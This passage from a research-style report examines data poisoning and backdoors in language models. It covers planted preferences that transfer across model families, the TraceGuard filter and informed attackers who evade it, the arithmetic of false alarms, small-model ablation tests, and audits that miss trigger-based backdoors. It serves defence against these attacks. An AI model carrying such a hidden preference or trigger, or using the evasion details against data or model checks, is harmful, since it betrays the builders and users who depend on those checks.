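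A few such answers in a web corpus would probably do very little. The attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Ordinary answers to similar questions probably counteract a general preference but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. The attack therefore mainly threatens builders who get much of their fine-tuning data from one supplier.

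The training method also affects how much of the preference transfers. The team fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the attack for three targets and found that updating every parameter always transferred the preference least. That transfer was weak at every learning rate tested, although the result for two of the targets comes from one random seed. A builder who can afford full fine-tuning has some reason to prefer it when training on data from an outside supplier.

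### Whether the supplier's identity is a useful signal

If nothing in the text reveals the poison, a record of where the text came from may be the only useful evidence in the data. Draganov and colleagues suggest combining such records with checks on whole datasets and audits of trained models, but they did not test any defence based on provenance, so their experiments support the idea only indirectly.

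The experiments show that knowing which model wrote the data is not enough to tell whether it is poisoned. The same two models, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, wrote both the poisoned datasets and the clean ones. A Content Credential that truthfully named Gemma-3 would have looked the same on both. Excluding everything Gemma-3 wrote would have removed the harmless data along with the poison.

Choosing a different model to train doesn't help much either. Answers written by Gemma-3 changed the preferences of models from OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Meta and Alibaba. In earlier work on subliminal learning, by contrast, traits passed between models through apparently unrelated text but mostly failed to transfer between model families.

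A useful record would identify who ran the model, which exact version they used and what instructions they gave it. The supplier could sign it, but a dishonest supplier could sign a false one. If trusted hardware recorded the model and its inputs, as in Atlas, the record would be harder to fake. For a dataset as small as Alpaca, the builder can avoid the problem by taking the original instructions, checking their hash and generating the answers in-house.

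Buying from several suppliers should help if most of them are honest, because each would contribute a smaller share of the data. *Phantom Transfer* did not test this. It mixed data from two models, but both halves were poisoned with the same target, and the trained model still named that target 22% to 44% of the time.

### A filter tested against informed attackers

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for image-caption datasets that looks for relationships between examples. A poisoned pair may look plausible by itself, but an attack usually needs many pairs that teach the same false association.

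TraceGuard uses a pretrained model to find the ten nearest neighbours of each image and each caption. It then ranks the image-caption pairs on six measures, including whether similar images have similar captions, whether a phrase recurs across the dataset, and whether a caption fits better with a phrase removed. It looks for a group of pairs that comes near the top of several rankings. The size of that group determines how much data it removes, so the builder doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

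Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 configurations, the attack's success rate was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

The few poisoned pairs the filter missed were sometimes enough for an attack. In one case, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. When the team removed only the poisoned pairs that the filter had found, the success rate was 79.0%. Removing the remaining poisoned pairs too lowered it to 1.6%.

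Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked. For two attacks, the filter still found all the poison when the attacker varied the text. For a third, varying the text lowered the share found to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both images and text hid 99% of the poison in one test, but it weakened the attack so much that it succeeded only 8.1% of the time even without a filter.

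TraceGuard did worse with small amounts of poison, and for one attack it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5% of the dataset. In the LAION-400M experiment by Carlini and colleagues, 0.00025% was enough for an attack to work, a rate 20,000 times lower than 5%. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixed-source dataset, so a builder can't treat its removals as evidence of an attack.

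### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of one billion documents are poisoned, and a filter finds all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It will raise about

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 false alarms

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. One person would need almost 17 years of full-time work to read all the flagged documents at two minutes each. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

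Deleting everything the filter flags is much easier and removes only 0.1% of the corpus. This is usually the better choice, unless the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of text. A million documents could be most of the corpus's text in a small language, or much of its technical documentation.

A builder who needs a shorter list can keep only the documents that two filters both flag. If each filter has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their mistakes are independent, only about 1,000 clean documents remain on the list. But if each finds 90% of the poison, both flag only 81% of it, so the list misses about 48 of the 250 poisoned documents. Deleting everything that either filter flags would miss only two or three, but would also remove about two million clean documents.

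Grouping the flagged documents by website can be more effective. If the billion documents come from five million sites with 200 documents each, the filter will wrongly flag an average of 0.2 documents per site. Only about 11 sites would have five or more flagged documents by chance. The real number would be higher, because an unusual writing style can trigger the filter on every page of a harmless site, but reviewers could still check a few thousand sites. The method doesn't work against an attacker who places one comment on each of 250 sites.

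### Training small models with and without a source

A builder can also test a suspect source more directly by comparing models trained with and without it, as Baracaldo and colleagues did. Using small models makes this much cheaper than the final training run. At the retraining prices used earlier, training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens costs about $60. Souly and colleagues' smallest model was the same size, so it is large enough to reveal at least a simple backdoor.

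The builder has to choose a training sample that suits the attack being tested for. Twelve billion tokens are about 0.2% of Dolma 3's final mix, so a random sample of that size would contain, on average, only half a document from a set of 250 poisoned ones. To test for a backdoor, the builder should include every document from the suspect source. To test for a general preference, the builder should keep the source's share of the data the same as in the full corpus, because a larger share would exaggerate its effect.

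Tests on small models can also underestimate what a larger model would learn. At the lowest poisoning rate Graf and colleagues tested, the shift was 3 points in their smallest model and 11 points in their largest. Reliably detecting the 3-point shift would take about 4,300 independent test questions per model, compared with about 300 for the 11-point shift. The builder should repeat each run with different random seeds, since two models trained on the same data will differ slightly.

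Draganov and colleagues found larger gaps when they repeated their attack with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. Poisoned data about Neil Armstrong had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, but it raised the rate of naming him by 20 points in the 12-billion model and 54 points in the 27-billion model. The effect did not always grow with model size, since the increase for Marie Curie was 58 points in the smallest model and 46 in the largest.

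Benchmark scores sometimes hint at poisoning even if the builder doesn't know the attacker's goal. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after fine-tuning on clean answers from Gemma-3 and 23% to 36% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data, with 70% for the clean answers and 56% to 63% for the poisoned ones. A builder would notice the gap only by comparing the suspect data with equivalent data from a trusted supplier. In the terminal-agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, benchmark scores showed no sign of the poisoning.

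Training a third model on the suspect source plus a harmless backdoor planted by the builder helps check the tests. If testers who don't know the trigger can't find this backdoor, their failure to find one in the suspect source is little evidence that the source is clean.

### Auditing the finished model

*Phantom Transfer* recommends auditing the model because an audit can reveal poison that every check on the data has missed. The team tried three kinds of audit on models with the pro-Reagan preference. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. In the second, the team asked simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" In the third, they had the open models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to".

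Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. With its standard instructions, it scored the clean model 6.4 out of 10 for behaviour that needs attention, and the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8. Direct questions worked much better. A GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models and in 30% of tests of the clean one. But it identified the problem as a steered preference in only 0% to 60% of tests, depending on the model. The clean model was a version of Gemma-3 in every comparison, so some of the differences may come from the type of model.

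The audits did worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 20% of tests for three of the models and 80% for the fourth, compared with 10% for the clean model. The questions never identified the backdoor, even though half of the training data for these models was poisoned, so too little poison doesn't explain the result.

The same experiments suggest a simple audit for planted preferences that appear without a trigger. Poisoned models named the attacker's choice about half the time and clean models almost never did, so asking about the right topic would have exposed the attack within minutes. An auditor wouldn't know the topic, but could ask about favourites in a thousand categories before and after fine-tuning and look for any answer that becomes common only afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this at scale. Draganov and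 colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, but did not try it on their own attack.

Tools that search for triggers usually look for a particular string of text. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers attacks in which the trigger is a whole task. For example, a poisoned model might insert biased content whenever someone asks it for a certain kind of writing. According to the paper, no previously known method finds both the task and the planted content when the auditor knows neither in advance. Another approach looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. How well this works depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned, according to Halloran and Bhatt's review of earlier work.

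An auditor has a better starting point if the builder has kept the corpus and can share the documents that filters flagged. There may be too many to read, but a program can extract their unusual phrases and try each one as a trigger. For gibberish backdoors, the program can measure whether the phrase makes the model's output less predictable, as Souly and colleagues did.

Some backdoors work too rarely for one attempt to reveal them. Hu and colleagues' rare-string trigger worked on only 1.8% of attempts, so even an auditor who knew the trigger would need about 165 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attacker's command at least once, assuming independent attempts.
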